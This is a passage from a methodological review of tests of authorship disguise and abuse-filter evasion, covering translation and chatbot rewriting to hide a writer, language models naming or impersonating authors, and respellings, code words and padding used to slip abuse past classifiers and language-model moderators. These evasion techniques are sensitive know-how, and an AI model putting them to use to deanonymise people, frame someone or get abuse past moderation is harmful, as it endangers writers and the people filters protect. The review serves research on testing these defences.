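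Neither Afroz and colleagues nor Juola, in his 2012 study, could run this test, because the replication essays did not exist yet. Juola described his 2019 study as preparation for "fuller work with Riddell’s data". Its results concern only the parodies, so they do not answer the question.

Even if the detector flagged none of the 21 control essays, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 13%, because a detector with that rate would flag none of them about 5% of the time (0.87^21). If the rate were 13%, recall were 86.1% and 1% of texts were disguised, only about 6% of flagged texts would be disguised. Showing with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1.5% would take about 200 control essays by different people, with none flagged.

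A better detector would also be trained on control essays, so that it learns to tell disguised descriptions from ordinary ones rather than descriptions from term papers. The final test should use new writers and a new subject, such as a first job, because a detector trained on neighbourhood essays may learn signs of disguise that appear only in descriptions of places.

### Is there a common trace of disguise?

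Juola believes that people share a sense of how somebody else would write. One of his test writers imitated McCarthy, and the six training texts most similar to the imitation were all other people's disguises, not McCarthy's own prose. But the imitators had all done the same exercise, which could explain the resemblance.

*Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, by Gröndahl and Asokan, takes the opposite view, concluding that there is no evidence that deception leaves a stylistic trace independent of content. The paper reviews research on lies, fake reviews and other deceptive texts. Several signs of deception recurred, but many also contradicted one another. Five studies linked deception to more first-person pronouns, and four to fewer. Fake hotel reviews contained unusually many positive words if they praised the hotel and unusually many negative words if they attacked it. The emotional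 language there depended on what the writer wanted readers to believe and was not a general sign of lying.

Afroz and colleagues argue that hiding one's style and lying change language in similar ways. Their evidence is that a classifier using the 20 lying features recognised many of the disguised texts. However, these features include sentence length, long words and personal pronouns, all of which would differ between a term paper and a description of a street even if both were honest and undisguised.

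Gröndahl and Asokan think that a detector can learn to recognise a particular method of disguising style, but that a trace common to every method is unlikely. Only two of the studies they reviewed tested whether obfuscation could be detected, and both used automatic rewriting. They do not discuss the detection results of Afroz and colleagues. Their conclusion is therefore a reasonable prediction about human disguise rather than a finding. The Drexel experiments give it some support. Unaided participants shortened their sentences while users of Anonymouth lengthened theirs, so a detector that looked for unusually short sentences would miss the Anonymouth users.

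A detector could still be useful even if no single trace appears in all disguised writing. If most people simplify their writing when they disguise it without advice, a program that recognised this habit might catch most of them, though it would also tend to flag people who always write simply. It would become less effective once writers knew which signs it used. Afroz and colleagues accept that people could learn to hide the 20 strongest signs, but suspect that the attempt might leave others.

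### Comparing a suspicious text with known writing

Another approach, Koppel and Schler's "unmasking", compares a disputed text with a particular person's known writing, so it does not require disguises to have anything in common. Suppose a company wants to know whether Anna wrote an unsigned letter in a disguised style. The method trains a classifier to distinguish the letter from her emails, removes the features that helped most, retrains it on the rest, and repeats this several times. If someone else wrote the letter, many differences should remain and accuracy should fall slowly. If Anna wrote it and changed only a few habits, accuracy should fall quickly once the features that reflect those habits are gone.

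Afroz and colleagues describe how Kacmarcik and Gamon changed the word counts of the *Federalist Papers* and then used unmasking to detect the changes, but they had only two candidate authors. With real letters, a change of topic could also leave many differences between two texts by the same person, and so make Anna's letter look like someone else's.

Known writing can also help to expose an imitation. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* mentions a study by Dinu and Nisioi that compared the Romanian writer Caragiale with authors who imitated him after his death. The frequency ranking of his most common words showed promise for distinguishing his work from theirs. A recent paper makes a similar claim about imitations by language models in its title, *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026). These methods test whether a particular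 author wrote a text. They could reject an imitation of Caragiale, but that wouldn't show it was a disguise, because they should also reject an ordinary story by somebody else.

### Detecting text that a program has altered

Automatic obfuscation can leave a different kind of trace, because a program that replaces words with supposed synonyms often chooses ones that do not fit. Gröndahl and Asokan mention a program that replaced "machine" with "car". In *A Girl Has A Name*, Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020) tried to detect such changes by measuring how smooth a text is, meaning how predictable its words are in context. "The dog slept by the fire" is smoother than "The hound slumbered by the blaze" because a language model gives its words higher probabilities.

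The detectors worked in three steps. First, a language model, either BERT or GPT-2, estimated each word's probability or its rank among the possible words. The detector then summarised these values, either by counting how many fell into each range or by plotting them from highest to lowest and passing the graph to an image-recognition network. Finally, a classifier used the summary to decide whether the document was original or altered.

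The altered documents came from Mutant-X, DS-PAN and a third program that moves measurements such as sentence length towards the collection's average. Mahmood and colleagues used academic passages from the Drexel corpus and a set of blog posts. They trained the detectors on documents by five authors and tested them on documents by five others. The programs altered existing documents instead of writing on a new topic, which largely avoids the problem with the Drexel disguises.

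The best detectors had F1 scores of 0.92 for the academic passages and 0.77 for the blog posts. When the altered group contained only texts that had misled an attribution program, the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.83. These successful disguises may have been easier to detect because the programs that altered them made the writing less smooth. However, the academic test contained only 30 of them.

The four scores average 0.87, but each comes from the best of 160 detectors on that collection, and a different detector scored highest each time. The researchers argue that a determined opponent would also try many detectors and choose the best. But an opponent cannot do this without already knowing which texts are altered, and half of the detectors averaged about 0.72 or less.

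The results also depended heavily on the program that altered the text. On the academic passages, the average error rate was 7% for DS-PAN, 48% for the program that moved texts towards the average, and 72% for Mutant-X. A company whose detector worked well against DS-PAN could therefore miss most texts from Mutant-X.

False alarms are a problem here too. For the blog posts, the best detector had a precision of 85% and a recall of 71% in a test where about 13% of the documents were altered. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the unaltered posts. If only 1% of 10,000 posts were altered, it would correctly flag 71 and wrongly flag about 180.

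Mahmood and colleagues also tested the two methods that had detected human disguise in 2012. On the four collections, Juola's character-trigram method scored between 0.24 and 0.63, and the Writeprints method between 0.49 and 0.71. Neither recognised automatic obfuscation nearly as well as the best smoothness detectors. The smoothness detectors may be no better at recognising human disguise, because a person who disguises her writing with short, common words could produce text smoother than her usual writing.

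## Testing writers who use translation or language models

People who want to disguise a text can now have a free translation site or a chatbot reword it in seconds, without knowing anything about function words. Someone trying to identify the writer can also paste the text into a language model and ask who wrote it, instead of collecting everybody's old emails and training a program on them.

### Translating a text there and back

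In round-trip translation, a program translates a text into another language and back. The writer hopes this will change her wording but keep her meaning. Brennan and colleagues tried this in 2012 with Google Translate and Bing Translator, using passages from the smaller Drexel collection of 12 authors. They chose German because it resembles English and Japanese because it doesn't, and they also sent passages through both languages in turn. In the replication, Wang and colleagues sent the 21 control essays through the same languages with Google Translate.

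| Accuracy with Google Translate | No translation | German | Japanese | German, then Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, synonym program | 84.5% | 80.5% | 84.8% | 75% |
| 2012, neural network | 65.9% | 58.7% | 44.4% | similar to Japanese |
| 2012, support vector machine | 65.1% | 50.1% | 46% | similar to Japanese |
| Replication, support vector machine, ten candidates | 36.6% | 26.5% | 23.6% | 28.9% |

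Brennan and colleagues concluded that translation was not a viable disguise, whereas Wang and colleagues called it surprisingly promising. Yet translating through Japanese lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points for two of the 2012 programs and by only 13 in the replication. As a share of the starting accuracy, the losses were similar, at 29% and 33% in 2012 and 36% in the replication. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Brennan and colleagues asked whether translation would keep a writer safe, which it does not if a program is still right 46% of the time. Wang and colleagues asked whether it lowered accuracy compared with the same essays untranslated.

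The translation systems also differed. In 2012, both services used statistical translation, which builds sentences from words and phrases that often correspond in existing translations. Google switched to neural translation in 2016, in which a neural network generates the sentence. The newer system might hide style better, but the comparison can't show whether it does because the texts and classifiers also changed.

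The 2012 passages came from the participants' earlier writing, so they probably shared subjects with the training texts. Translating a passage into another language and back doesn't change its subject. This may be why the synonym program, which ignores the most common words and compares the rest, lost no accuracy on passages translated into Japanese and back. The support vector machine in the 2012 translation test used the nine features of Basic-9, not Writeprints-Static. In the replication, the essays were on a new subject and most of the features were function words, which translation often replaces. For example, "upon" came back as "on", and "However, nowadays" as "But today". To measure the effect of neural translation, a tester would have to translate the same texts with an old and a new system and use the same classifier for both.

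The choice of translation service can affect accuracy, which in 2012 averaged 12 points lower after translation with Bing than with Google. A tester should record the service and the date, since companies update these systems without telling users.

One advantage of the replication's translation test over its test of human disguise is that it compares the same essays before and after translation. But 21 writers is still a very small sample. With 20 candidates, accuracy fell from 30.2% to 19.6% on the Japanese route, or from about six writers correctly identified to about four. If two writers went from identified to missed and nobody went the other way, chance alone would produce a result like this a quarter of the time. The three routes differed from one another by less than one writer, so there is no good reason to prefer the Japanese route. Translation requires no volunteers, so a tester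 could enlarge the sample by translating texts by several hundred known authors in an afternoon.

The 2012 translations often damaged the meaning. A sentence from *The Road* about how "the things you put into your head are there forever" came back from the two-language route as "You are dead, that there always is set". A simpler sentence about crossing a city at noon kept its meaning, but it changed too little to disguise the writing much.

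Wang and colleagues found that the newer translations rarely changed the meaning drastically, though one changed a participant's description of himself as a drywall "installator" to drywall "information". Spelling mistakes caused particular trouble. "Footbal" became "foot bales", while "optomistic" survived translation through German unchanged, which could give away someone who always spells it that way.

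A real writer would notice the foot bales and correct them, since the text comes back in her own language. Both studies measured accuracy on the program's raw output. Corrections would make the text clearer but might restore some of her writing habits, so a tester should let participants edit the translation and then test the version they would send. Wang and colleagues also warn whistleblowers against online services, because an employer or government that monitors internet traffic could see that someone was using one.

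### Asking a language model who wrote a text

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave five language models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no list of candidates, writing samples or web access, so their only other source of information about a writer was their training data.

The largest of the six collections contained 15,136 reviews that 3,342 reviewers had written for ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. A researcher who had helped to run the conference did this part of the experiment alone. A second collection had 398 private reviews by six people. The other four contained public writing from after 22 September 2026, the release date of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, one of the tested models.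 They were made up of 1,559 journal reviews, 120 papers on language technology, 206 stories, and 1,258 comments by 860 users of Reddit, a discussion site where most people use pseudonyms.

An answer was correct only if the name or username matched exactly, apart from details such as accents and titles. The researchers relaxed this for the ICML reviews, where they accepted shortened first names and missing middle names, and for the papers, where any co-author would do. On the ICML reviews, the five models scored as follows:

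| Model | Developer | Reviewers named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 5.4% |

Picking at random from the list of 3,342 reviewers would give the right answer 0.03% of the time, and the models did not have the list. Random guessing is too easy a standard, though, because a review of a paper on a narrow topic narrows the candidates to the few dozen people who work on it. The writers were not told to disguise their style, so these figures are closer to Ac, the accuracy on cooperative texts, than to Ad, though some reviewers may have left out obvious clues.

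### Writers the model already knows

The results depended heavily on the model's familiarity with the writer. Desai and colleagues gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0 and 76% of those it rated 3. On Reddit, it named the user behind 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people with no earlier activity there. Its overall Reddit rate of 31% would be misleading for either group.

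These ratings measure more than how much somebody writes. Given one Reddit account that Opus 5.5 could identify and one that it could not, the model rates the identifiable account as more familiar about 89% of the time. Choosing by number of recent posts gives the right account only 78% of the time. A tester could therefore ask for a familiarity rating before the test and report accuracy separately for well-known and unknown writers.

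This method is unlikely to identify an employee who has published nothing, but her employer can still train an ordinary classifier on her emails. If someone posts a lot under her own name, a stranger might identify her with this method without having any samples of her writing. A disguise that works against one kind of classifier may fail against the other, so a tester needs to try both.

The models also use clues other than style. Fable 5.2 named the author of 80% of the journal reviews in which reviewers cited their own work, and 17% of the rest. To find out how much a paper's topic reveals, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers and asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on the same problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, and 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked to name the author, it was right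 76% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that topic alone is not enough. But a full paper also contains far more content than its abstract, such as the methods its authors favour, so the last 23 points need not come from style. Similarly, a whistleblower who disguises her style perfectly could still be identified if she mentions a meeting that only four people attended.

Some details of the set-up affected the results enough that a tester should fix them in advance.

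- Companies let users choose how long a model reasons before it answers. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 knew only a little, raising this setting from the lowest to the highest level increased accuracy from 8% to 38%. It made almost no difference for accounts that the model knew well.
- Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used it through Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 when they connected to the model directly. A tester who used only the first route might conclude that the model protects people's anonymity.
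- In five runs on the same comments, total accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. However, Fable 5.2 was right all five times for only 25% of comments and wrong all five times for 63%, so for the remaining 12% the result depended on the run.

The model's confidence is useful too. Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time on the quarter of public texts where it gave a confidence of 25% or more. An investigator could ignore the other answers and still have about four fifths of the correct ones. The 87% may not hold for disguised texts, and a tester should measure it again on those because a confident wrong answer can do more harm than no answer.

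### Having a language model rewrite the text

Desai and colleagues then tested a defence that anyone with a chatbot could use. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite every text twice to make the author's style less identifiable while keeping the content and meaning. They then tested whether Opus 5.5 and Argon could identify the author of each version, and averaged the results.

| Texts | Model naming the author | Original | Rewritten |
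|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Private reviews | both | 40.7–41.2% | 14.9–15.6% |
| Journal reviews | both | 20.8–23.5% | 14.8–15.2% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting removed over a third of Opus 5.5's correct answers on Reddit but only about a tenth on the papers. We would expect this if Opus 5.5 identified who wrote the papers mainly from their content, which the rewriting had to preserve. Writers very familiar to Opus 5.5 were also hard to disguise. Of 34 stories by such writers, it attributed 32 correctly before rewriting and 27.5 on average afterwards. The fall was largest on the private reviews, but only six people wrote those, so a few individuals could account for much of it.

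It is less clear that the instruction to hide the author's style made any difference. The models had to name a human author, and they seldom could when a text seemed machine-written. When a commercial detector flagged a journal review as AI-generated, they correctly named its author only 1–4% of the time. Asking Argon only to tidy up the grammar might therefore have lowered accuracy too. A tester could check this by adding a third version of each text, rewritten by the same model without any instruction about style.

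An average over two rewrites also does not measure how well a persistent person could hide. Until recently, someone writing an anonymous letter had no feedback, but now she can ask a language model who wrote her draft and try again if it names her. On Reddit, each rewrite hid the author of roughly 38% of the comments that Opus 5.5 could otherwise attribute. If rewrites succeeded independently, at least one of five would work 91% of the time (1 − 0.62^5). The true figure is probably lower because all five would contain the same facts.

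A writer can check her draft only against models that exist when she sends it. Her letter may stay online for years, and anyone who wants to identify her can wait for a better model. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, which was less than two months older. Testers should therefore date their results for rewritten text, keep the texts, and test them again on later models.

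### Passing for a particular person

Language models could also help someone to frame a colleague. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* tested this with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on emails, text messages and tweets. The researchers gave the model samples of a target's writing and asked it to rewrite someone else's text in the target's style. They tried four kinds of prompt, ranging from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted three plans and five versions and voted for the best.

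Six verification methods then compared each imitation with the target's known writing and scored it with a log-likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the target wrote the text than if someone else did. Its logarithm is positive if the evidence favours the target, negative if it favours someone else, and near zero if it favours neither. Most of the scores were negative, and the elaborate prompts had no consistent advantage over the simple one. One method, AdHominem, often gave inconclusive scores near zero.

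Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations of a writer more reliably than genuine texts by other people, so they were more likely to wrongly attribute another person's text to that writer than an imitation. On the emails, a neural network called LUAR had a 69% higher rejection rate for imitations than for genuine emails by other people. Because no rate can exceed 100%, LUAR must have rejected at most 59% of those genuine emails.

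The researchers suggest this happened because the imitations had a more varied vocabulary than the targets' own writing, whereas people tend to repeat their favourite phrases. LUAR may partly have been recognising machine-written text. If so, it might do worse once the impersonator edits the result by hand. The experiment also used only one source text for each type of writing, so an unusual text could have affected every imitation of that type.

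Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, had six newer models imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. They used LUAR to turn each review into an embedding and measured the distances between them. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people 0.371. They counted an imitation as successful if it was less than 0.265 from the sample the model had seen. Most of the models had difficulty meeting this threshold. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but largely by copying sentences and phrases from the sample.

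The measure is unreliable when a model copies, because any text that repeats the sample will be close to it. A tester should show the model some of the target's texts and compare the imitation with other texts by the target that the model has not seen. Gupta and Ishihara also chose reviewers with an unusually consistent style, and found that consistent writers were easier to imitate, so the models would probably do even worse on typical reviewers.

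These distances also show why hiding and impersonation need separate tests. Suppose a chatbot rewrites Anna's letter so that it is 0.37 from both her usual writing and Ben's. A verifier with a cutoff of 0.265 would reject both of them as the author, so Anna has hidden successfully but failed to frame Ben. So when a verification method rejects an imitation, that is no evidence that it could identify the imitator.

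Whether an impersonation succeeds also depends on the method. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues, who used more strategic attacks with openly available models and reported success rates of up to 92% for obfuscation and 78% for impersonation. Because these are maximum rates, the low-effort prompts in the two 2026 studies are a better guide to what a casual user would achieve.

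Models may be better at imitating people who are already familiar to them. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and the name of a forum, asked for two comments in that user's style, and then asked it to name the author of each. Among 166 accounts that it rated as familiar and could identify from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the right user for 74 (45%). It did so for none of the 149 accounts that it did not rate as familiar and could not identify. However, the same model wrote and judged the comments. If it wrongly associated a user with semicolons, it would put them in the imitation and then attribute the imitation to that user because of them. A different model or an ordinary verification method would be a fairer judge.

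### Training on rewritten text

Anyone can run the same rewriting programs, so the people who build a classifier can also rewrite its training texts. Zhai and colleagues used the programs DS-PAN and Mutant-X to rewrite the posts of their 15 bloggers. They kept the training set at 1,200 posts and varied which versions of the posts it contained.

| Training posts | Original test posts | Rewritten by DS-PAN | Rewritten by Mutant-X |
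|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| DS-PAN | 57.3% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
| Mutant-X | 72.0% | 48.5% | 75.7% |
| Both programs | 68.3% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Both programs and original | 66.3% | 61.2% | 68.8% |

Training the classifier on output from the program that disguised the posts restored most of the lost accuracy. For Mutant-X, accuracy rose from 44.3% to 75.7%, almost the level for undisguised posts. The rewriting evidently left many of the authors' habits in place, and the classifier could learn which ones from examples.

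Training on posts rewritten by one program did not reliably help with posts rewritten by another. Training on DS-PAN raised accuracy on Mutant-X posts by 13 points, less than half the gain from training on Mutant-X itself. With training on Mutant-X, accuracy on DS-PAN posts fell from 50.7% to 48.5%, a difference of only six or seven posts out of 300. Zhai and colleagues write that training on rewritten posts always tends to help, but this result doesn't support "always".

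Training a classifier on all three versions lowered its accuracy on original posts by 10.4 points. If a share q of the posts in use is rewritten, half by each program, the ordinary classifier's overall accuracy is 76.7 − 29.2q, and that of the classifier trained on all three versions is 66.3 − 1.3q. The second classifier is more accurate only if q is above 0.37. Below that, the training might still be worthwhile if the disguised posts mattered most. Another option is to detect the rewriting first and pass each post to a classifier trained for the program that was used, but a wrong guess about the program would lower accuracy by about 20 points.

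Neither program is a language model, so we can't use these figures to predict results for text rewritten by a chatbot. A tester could use the same design for chatbots, training the classifier on text rewritten by one company's model and testing it on text rewritten by another's. Mutant-X tailors its changes to one classifier, so a complete test would also run it again on the retrained classifier.

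### Scoring the loss of meaning

An automatic score is the easiest way to check whether a rewritten text has kept its meaning. Zhai and colleagues used METEOR, which rates from 0 to 1 how well the words of two texts match, with some allowance for synonyms and word order. Texts rewritten by DS-PAN averaged 0.38, and those rewritten by Mutant-X averaged 0.46.

Scores based on matching words are a poor way to judge disguised writing because they penalise new wording, which is what the writer wants. If a program changes "The director did not approve the payment" to "The director did approve the payment", nearly every word matches, but the accusation is reversed. A thorough and accurate paraphrase would score much lower. It is better to list the facts the text must convey and ask people who don't know how it was produced to check each one. For an anonymous complaint, these facts might be who did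 what, when, and how the writer knows.

A rewritten letter should count as a success only if it keeps the essential facts and the classifier fails to identify its author. Otherwise, a program could score well by producing nonsense. Suppose a model rewrites 100 letters, 20 of them lose an essential fact, and a classifier identifies who wrote 15 of the 100. If 12 of those 15 are among the 80 usable letters, the rewriting succeeded 68 times, not 85.

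### Keeping aided and unaided writers apart

Results for rewriting by a language model should not be used in place of results on unaided people. People who disguise their writing without help tend to use shorter sentences and plainer words, whereas GPT-4o's imitations had an unusually varied vocabulary. The rewriting in these experiments also kept the original content, while a person planning a new letter can leave out a revealing detail. People also differ in skill, so a program's average is a poor guide to how many of them would give themselves away. The essays from 2012 or 2019 are equally unsuitable for predicting how well people can disguise their writing with a chatbot.

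A tester who wants to know about both unaided and aided disguise should collect from each participant an ordinary text, a disguise written without tools and a disguise made with any tool, in random order and on randomly assigned subjects. It is hard to make sure the unaided texts are unaided. The detector flagged 770 of the 1,559 journal reviews, which suggests many people now use language models for writing they are supposed to do themselves. Paid volunteers have at least as much reason to save time. They could write under supervision, or the tester could record their typing and promise full payment to anyone who admits to using a chatbot.

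The samples of earlier writing raise the same problem. If a chatbot polished Anna's reports for the past two years, a classifier trained on them will partly learn the chatbot's style and may fail to recognise a letter she wrote herself, even if she didn't disguise her writing. A tester could ask for writing from before such tools were common, but people's style changes over the years, which also makes them harder to recognise. The safest samples are recent texts written under the same supervision as the test essays, although few people will write several thousand words for a small fee.

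## Testing abuse filters against users who respell words

An authorship program combines evidence from many small writing habits, so a writer usually has to change a lot of habits to avoid being identified. An abuse filter depends mostly on what a comment says, and a single word often decides the result. A user who respells that word may get the comment through without changing anything else. But other people must still recognise the insult, so she can't change the word as freely as an employee can change the style of an anonymous letter.

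### Why people can read a word that a filter misses

Suppose members of a gardening forum start calling each other "turnip" as an insult, and the forum trains its filter to block the word. One member writes "turnyp" instead. Readers still understand her because the word looks and sounds almost the same and the rest of the comment leads them to expect an insult. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, cite research showing that people can read words accurately even when the inner letters are out of order.

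The simplest filters give each known word a weight, so "turnyp" adds nothing to the score. Models such as BERT split an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces that they know from training, so "turnyp" might become "turn" and "yp". The model has learned about "turn" from sentences about corners and pages, and has probably learned very little about "yp", so neither piece has the meaning it learned for "turnip". *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) describes how a small change in spelling can greatly and unpredictably change the numbers that represent a word. Swapping two letters also produces different pieces in different words, so a classifier that has learned to handle one swap may not recognise the next.

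A model can still use the rest of the comment. "Only a turnyp would write this" is probably an insult, whatever a turnyp is.

### Respellings invented by a program

Kurita and colleagues noticed that the standard collections of toxic comments came from places with no filter, so the writers had no reason to hide their insults. In the terms used for authorship, these data were cooperative. To imitate users trying to evade a filter, the researchers wrote a program that altered the test comments. It used a large set of labelled comments to find the 50,000 words most strongly associated with toxicity, then scrambled their letters, inserted look-alike characters or substituted similar words. It also repeated harmless phrases at the end of a comment to dilute the abuse.

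BERT's recall fell from 91.4% to 59.7% on Wikipedia comments and from 72.1% to 34.2% on tweets. The recall of a simpler classifier that relied on whole words fell from 82.2% to 34.4% on the Wikipedia comments. These figures combine respelling with the added phrases, so they don't show the effect of respelling alone. Ten people also rated original and altered versions of 200 comments, and no one saw both versions of the same comment. The ratings did not differ significantly, so most of the abuse probably remained recognisable.

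A program of this kind can produce any number of test comments, and the tester knows exactly what changed in each. But it makes only the changes its rules allow, and real users may never make some of those.

### Respellings collected from real users

*CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes CrypText, a database of over 2 million spellings that people had already used, grouped under more than 400,000 sounds. Most of the spellings came from public collections of rumours, hate speech and bullying, and a program added new ones from Twitter.

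CrypText gives each spelling a code that keeps its first two characters and represents the later sounds by numbers, treating look-alike characters as the same. "Turnip" and "turnyp" therefore share a code. When someone looks up "turnip", the program returns spellings with the same code that differ from it by no more than three single-character changes. With these default settings, it would miss "tyrnip", because the second letter is different, and any substitute word that sounds nothing like "turnip".

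The 2 million entries include correctly spelled words and harmless variants, so there are fewer than 2 million disguises, and the entries average only about five per sound. Some respellings are also meant to attract attention. Someone who writes "democRATs" wants readers to notice the word "rats". Le and colleagues found that 67% of tweets retrieved with the normal spelling were negative, compared with 87% when the search included respellings. That links respelling to hostility, but people who write hostile puns may not be trying to get past a filter.

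CrypText can also insert its respellings into other texts. When it altered 25% of the text, the accuracy of Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxic comments, fell by nearly 10%. But the program chose the words at random. If a comment has twelve words and one is an insult, changing three random words leaves the insult intact three quarters of the time. A real user would respell the insult first, so she might evade detection much more often than this test suggests.

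*Perturbations in the Wild*, the earlier paper behind this method, reported attack success rates of about 83% against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa. Human judges rated its respellings 50% better at preserving meaning and 40% better at passing for human writing than those of TextBugger, a program that invents its own. Sperduti and Moreo use the term "hybrid" for test data that combine real misspellings with otherwise correct sentences. People invented the paper's respellings, but software inserted them, so the success rates don't measure how often users get past a filter.

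Ye, Le and Lee (2025), in *NoisyHate*, built a test set from respellings that people had written and had other people verify it. They report that these respellings differ from the algorithm-generated ones in earlier toxic test sets. However, if the checkers rejected spellings they couldn't understand, they may have removed some that members of a particular forum would have recognised immediately. A tester also needs innocent comments alongside the abusive ones, because a filter that blocked every comment would get a perfect score on a set that contained only abuse.

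### Language models and algospeak

BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards, and the results above are now mainly of historical interest. More recent tests use large language models as moderators and cover more than respelling. Many concern algospeak, the vocabulary people use to evade automated moderation while staying clear to other users. It includes respellings, code words, emoji and roundabout descriptions.

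For *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19. A researcher altered each one using seven strategies at five levels, from about 10% to about 50% of the words, producing 700 items. Seven language models were then tested on whether they detected the misinformation. When words were respelled in ways that did not form another word, six of the seven models stayed above 50% detection at every level. When code words were used, detection by most models fell to 50% somewhere between about 1.7 and 2.7 on the five-level scale. The paper gives this point for GPT-4o mini as 2.7 in one place and 3.7 in another.

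These results suggest that respelling has become a much weaker disguise, at least against models like these. It is less clear that code words are a strong one. Fillies and colleagues describe the writer's aim as maximising

U(1 − D)

where U is the share of readers who understand the message and D is the probability that the filter detects it. If 95% of readers understand a respelling and the filter catches it 80% of the time, the result is 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.19. A code word that the filter catches only 20% of the time scores 0.32 if 40% of readers understand it, but 0.08 if only 10% do. Among people who all know the code, it scores 0.8.

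Fillies and colleagues did not measure U with human readers. They asked the models to restore the original words, and GPT-4o mini succeeded in only about 40% of cases after a single code word was substituted. If people did no better, many of the altered statements no longer communicated the false claim, and failing to flag them was not really a mistake. The experiment also included no true statements, so a model could have scored well by flagging anything odd. And the researcher altered words in order of importance, as rated by GPT-4o, help that an ordinary user wouldn't normally have.

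Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tested newer models on posts by real users. They collected 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts between October 2025 and May 2026, and two trained annotators marked the coded expressions. About 45% of the posts contained at least one. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 then looked for coded language, first with a short prompt and then with a guide describing 11 ways to encode a meaning. The following table shows the share of coded posts that GPT-5.4 found, for five of the 11:

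| How the post hides a meaning | Posts | Without the guide | With the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | 151 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Similar sound | 331 | 64.7% | 76.4% |
| Indirect description | 135 | 65.2% | 76.3% |
| Formal code, such as numbers for letters | 63 | 58.7% | 95.2% |
| Existing word or sign with a new meaning | 128 | 56.2% | 71.1% |

Altered spelling was again easier to detect than an ordinary word with a new meaning. A post counted as found even if the model had noticed a different coded expression in it, so the figures may overstate how often the model detected the harder categories.

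The guide also increased false alarms. The published averages imply that GPT-5.4 found about 60% of coded posts without the guide and 77% with it. The share of other posts that it wrongly flagged rose from about 7% to 10%. If 100 of 10,000 posts were coded, the model with the guide would correctly flag about 77 posts and wrongly flag nearly 1,000. The real number of false alarms might be lower, because the researchers deliberately included many posts with words that people often use as code.

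A post can be correctly flagged as coded without being abusive. Firoozfar and colleagues point out that vulnerable people discuss sensitive subjects using the same methods that others use to spread abuse, so they advise against automatically removing flagged posts. Neither study tested a platform's own moderation system, so these figures don't show how much algospeak gets through on TikTok.

### Restoring the usual spelling

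One remedy is spelling normalisation, in which a program replaces unusual spellings with standard ones before the filter classifies the text. CrypText first looks for English words that have the same sound code as the unfamiliar spelling and differ from it by only a few characters. A language model then estimates how well each candidate fits the surrounding words, and the program picks the best. For example, the filter receives "turnip" instead of "turnyp" and can use what it has already learned.

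The program will sometimes correct a word that was already right. A forum member might write "I like the turnup on those trousers", and if the program changes "turnup" to "turnip", the filter may block a compliment. Leaving all real words alone would prevent this, but then anyone could disguise the insult "turnip" as "turnup". Kurita and colleagues similarly note that some words have both an innocent use and a use as disguised profanity, and that a program can tell the two apart only by context.

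Dialect makes the problem worse. Sperduti and Moreo explain that people may choose a spelling to represent how they speak or to show that they belong to a group, and that there is often no single correct form. For example, "labor" and "labour" are both standard. A program that corrects every spelling that isn't in its dictionary will change some people's writing far more often than others'.

An overall false positive rate can hide this. Suppose 980 of 1,000 comments are innocent, and 100 of those are in a dialect. If normalisation makes the filter block five of the dialect comments and none of the others, the overall false positive rate rises by only half a percentage point, but people who write in the dialect lose one comment in twenty. A tester should therefore run the filter with and without normalisation on innocent comments in each dialect the forum's members use, and report the rates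 separately.

Harmless swearing needs its own check, because if a filter blocks it in its usual spelling, normalisation will make the filter block the respelled version too. Surge AI, a company that released a set of profane comments for testing, found that Perspective gave 61% of the harmless ones a toxicity score above 0.9. The test is undated, and Perspective may have changed since.

Training the filter on respelled comments avoids the separate correction step. Kurita and colleagues found that this helped the classifier handle altered text but made it less accurate on ordinary comments. The developer must also guess which words people will alter.

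### Why a collection of respellings ages

A respelling works best before the filter's developers know about it. Once they add "turnyp" to the training data, the filter will recognise it, and members who want to insult each other will switch to something else. The filter will then score higher on a test set that still contains "turnyp", even if it is no better at recognising the spellings members now use. Publishing the test set speeds this up, because developers can train on it and a language model's training data may already include it.

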